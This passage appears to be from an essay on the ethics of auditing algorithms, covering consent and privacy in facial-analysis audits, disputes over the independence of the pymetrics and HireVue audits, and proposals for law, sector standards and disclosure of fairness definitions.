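In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) describe a conflict between balanced representation and privacy in their own audit of facial analysis products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Their test set used photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. They took the photographs from a public collection in which more than 80% of the images were of white people. To balance the groups, they had to draw more heavily on the few images of Black people, who therefore bore more of the privacy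 risk.

None of the celebrities had agreed to take part. The researchers considered them effectively unreachable, and an opt-out would have meant little to people who didn't know they were included. Any opt-outs would also have changed the test from one audit to the next.

Using photographs of film stars is easier to defend than using photographs of private individuals. Raji and colleagues mention a dataset that IBM made from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. An auditor could comply with every licence and still use pictures in a way that most of the people affected would have refused.

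Auditors who ask for consent get less data. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* describes Robin, a browser plug-in that University of Amsterdam researchers built to study what personalised websites show to real users. The team designed an informed consent procedure, restricted the tool to approved websites, and required a written justification for adding one. This seems a good model for audits that rely on volunteers, though volunteers can't consent for friends whose posts appear on the same page.

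An auditor who tests a hospital's hiring tool with fictitious nurses' CVs has to do it in secret, because asking the recruiters for permission would ruin the test. If a fictitious nurse gets an interview slot, a real one may lose it. The auditor could reduce this harm by withdrawing each application as soon as the tool has scored it, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

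### When an audit harms the people it should protect

Raji and colleagues found a pattern suggesting that companies fix the problems that auditors publicise. Earlier public audits had tested how accurately Microsoft's and Amazon's products classified gender, but had not tested Clarifai's. The table gives the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the groups each product served best and worst.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
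|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |

Three companies are too few to prove the explanation. Still, a reader who saw only the gender results could easily think Microsoft and Amazon had solved the problem.

It may also be wrong to help improve a product at all. Software that classifies people as male or female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended, and an audit that leads the company to equalise its error rates may make the task look respectable. Some auditors would refuse to test such a product. Others would say that companies will sell it anyway, so it should at least not fail more often for Black women. Raji and colleagues think an audit should begin by questioning the product's purpose, and that passing a test like theirs should never be enough to justify using the product.

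Naming companies in public audits puts pressure on them, but it can also make them harder to audit. After being named, IBM removed facial recognition from a product that anyone could use, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. These changes kept some developers from using flawed software. But business customers might still have been using it, and outside auditors had lost their cheapest way to test it.

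### Who pays, and what to call the result

The open letter about pymetrics was part of a longer argument about independence. The recruitment company called the study of its software a "third-party audit", while the study, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, uses the term "cooperative audit". pymetrics has applicants play a set of games and compares their results with those of a client's successful employees. The auditors found that its software enforced the four-fifths rule, as the company claimed. They also found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without checking it for bias. However, the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

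Before they started, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Asian women. They also didn't examine whether the games measure anything relevant to the job. An applicant who read that the product had passed an audit could easily assume that someone had checked this.

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) criticise both the paper and the computing conference that published it. They object to pymetrics' funding and to the fact that four of the paper's eight authors were employees of the company, including its chief executive. The company then marketed its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues also doubt that the paper would have been published if its results had contradicted the company's claims.

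The auditors had anticipated much of this. The money went to their university as a grant, and all arrived before they delivered their findings. They didn't tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they put the contract and budget online. According to the paper, the company's employees did not write or alter the methods or results. The auditors also argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working for free. Pymetrics had taken the four-fifths rule from American regulators.

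These safeguards left the company little influence over the audit's findings, but it still helped choose the questions. The contract originally provided only for a report that pymetrics could give to its clients. After the audit, when they presumably knew the result, the auditors and the company agreed to write a public paper. The auditors could have published an unfavorable result on their own, but it seems very unlikely that the chief executive would have signed it.

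The dispute over HireVue was more about how to describe an audit. O'Neil's firm ORCAA examined the company's ready-made assessments for early-career and campus recruitment. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (ORCAA, 2020) states this scope at the start. HireVue (2021) announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", quoting the audit. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), many critics called the announcement a publicity stunt because the audit hadn't covered HireVue's evaluation of candidates as a whole.

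HireVue had a case too. Its announcement disclosed that ORCAA had examined an early-career assessment, which it described as a representative use case. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Zuloaga, speaking for HireVue, called the method holistic because the auditors interviewed many stakeholders and listed their concerns for the company to address. HR Brew also reported that anyone could by then download the full report. But the report stated that the audit was not comprehensive, and HireVue was still testing how accents related to video interview scores, which candidates with strong accents would have wanted to know before reading the claim "work as advertised".

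Both companies could have avoided much of the criticism by describing their audits more plainly. pymetrics could have written: "In 2020, academics whose university we funded checked that our standard software enforces the four-fifths rule. They did not test whether our games predict job performance." This is less impressive than "independently audited", which is probably why companies don't volunteer it. Auditors could require such a statement in their contracts.

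### Whose agreement counts

Even if every auditor preferred equal positive predictive value to equal false positive rates, defendants would have good reason to object. Auditors know more about measuring errors, but defendants can go to prison because of them. Companies know what a change would cost and applicants know how a rejection would affect them, but neither has an obvious right to decide for the other.

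Young and colleagues say the conference that published the pymetrics paper "manufactures" consensus by presenting company-funded and critical research together. In 2021 its sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft as well as charitable foundations, and few of its organisers came mainly from civil rights or activist groups. Young and colleagues want the conference to make room for open disagreement instead. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should recognise how much power they have when they decide what is relevant, and should help the public contest both algorithms and the institutions that use them.

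Inviting people affected by a system to take part doesn't guarantee them any influence. *Who Audits the Auditors?* mentions that in 2020 the campaign group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and campaigners together, because it saw a shrinking role for civil society. Members of New York City's task force on automated decisions criticised the city's 2019 report as weak and said it didn't reflect their consensus.

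Some groups can join AI standards work more easily than others. In 2025, American standards developers still didn't have to fund consumers' participation, and in 2026, NIST's AI consortium favoured organisations with technical staff. This evidence doesn't show whether standards would be better if more of the people affected took part.

The people affected by an algorithm wouldn't all want the same thing. A defendant who stays out of trouble wants a risk tool to make fewer wrongful flags, while someone who lives next door to a violent offender may want fewer misses. Women rejected by a CV screener may disagree with women it selected. Participation would still help expose harms that experts overlook, but a committee with two applicants on it can't claim to speak for all applicants.

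Countries also disagree about which harms matter. Britain's Online Safety Act, as Terzis and colleagues describe it, concentrates on illegal content and protecting children, after political opposition led the government to drop rules on content that is legal but harmful to adults. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes. An auditor examining the same recommender system could properly look for different harms under each law. Hiring audits have the same problem, since one that used American racial categories wouldn't reveal caste discrimination in India.

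### Letting the law decide

The simplest proposal is for legislatures to choose which values an audit tests for. Unlike members of a standards committee, legislators are elected and can be voted out. A rule that applies to everyone also stops companies from picking a measure they pass.

However, laws often leave out the difficult part. The British and EU laws require platforms to assess their algorithms, but Terzis and colleagues note that they don't specify how. When a law is specific, it can also exclude people. The auditors of pymetrics didn't test combined groups partly because American regulators don't treat them as protected. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women:

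- Men: 90/200 = 45%. Women: 80/200 = 40%. Ratio: 0.89.
- White applicants: 90/200 = 45%. Black applicants: 80/200 = 40%. Ratio: 0.89.
- Black women: 30%. Highest group: 50%. Ratio: 0.60.

The tool passes the four-fifths rule for sex and for race, although Black women do much worse than any other group. The law should still set the minimum, because someone has to and legislatures have the best claim to do so, but auditors should also check groups the law doesn't name.

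### Setting standards by sector

Different sectors could have different standards. Chouldechova's view of equal selection rates suggests that a measure suited to hiring may make little sense in a criminal court. People within a sector also know its errors better than outsiders do. Most respondents to the 2022 survey wanted separate agencies to oversee audits in their own industries.

People in the same sector can disagree as deeply as people in different sectors. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about one product in one county. A criminal justice standard would have had to choose between their measures, and a committee made up mainly of people who buy and sell risk scores would probably have rejected the defendants' measure. Sector standards are useful because they make the argument more specific, but one side still has to prevail.

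### Agreeing on the procedure

People who can't agree on an outcome may still agree on how to reach a decision. A standard could require a company to consult applicants, compare several fairness measures, record its reasons and allow appeals, without specifying the result. Raji and colleagues cite studies of tax in Australia and Malaysia in which auditors examined companies' internal practices as well as their paperwork. The companies became more compliant and felt less intimidated.

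Tax is a favourable case, though, because the law says how much a company owes and an official can check whether it paid. Fairness has no equivalent figure. A company could hold three meetings with applicants, write down all their objections and still keep the measure it had already chosen. The record would help an outsider challenge the choice, but following the procedure shouldn't count as evidence that the outcome is fair.

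### Disclosing the value choices

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose "ethical disclosure by default" for European AI standards. The standards would require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the ethical decision to people closer to where the system is used. For the CV screener, the auditor might write: "We tested for equal selection rates, as the employer asked, but did not test whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men."

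The easiest proposal to adopt now is that auditors should say which definition of fairness they tested, because people who disagree about fairness can still agree on that. Stating the definition also makes it harder to present a choice of values as a technical finding.

But disclosure doesn't give people any power to act on what they learn. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, as New York's hiring law allows, and a rejected nurse who reads the report can't choose a different screener. Young and colleagues cite medical guidelines that make a similar point about conflicts of interest, which can remain unmanaged after disclosure.

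Disclosure therefore works best alongside a legal minimum. A legislature could set a minimum selection ratio for hiring tools and require auditors to report error rates. Suppose the CV screener met the ratio but rejected 30% of qualified women and 15% of qualified men. It would pass, but the women could take these figures to the employer, the regulator or lawmakers.
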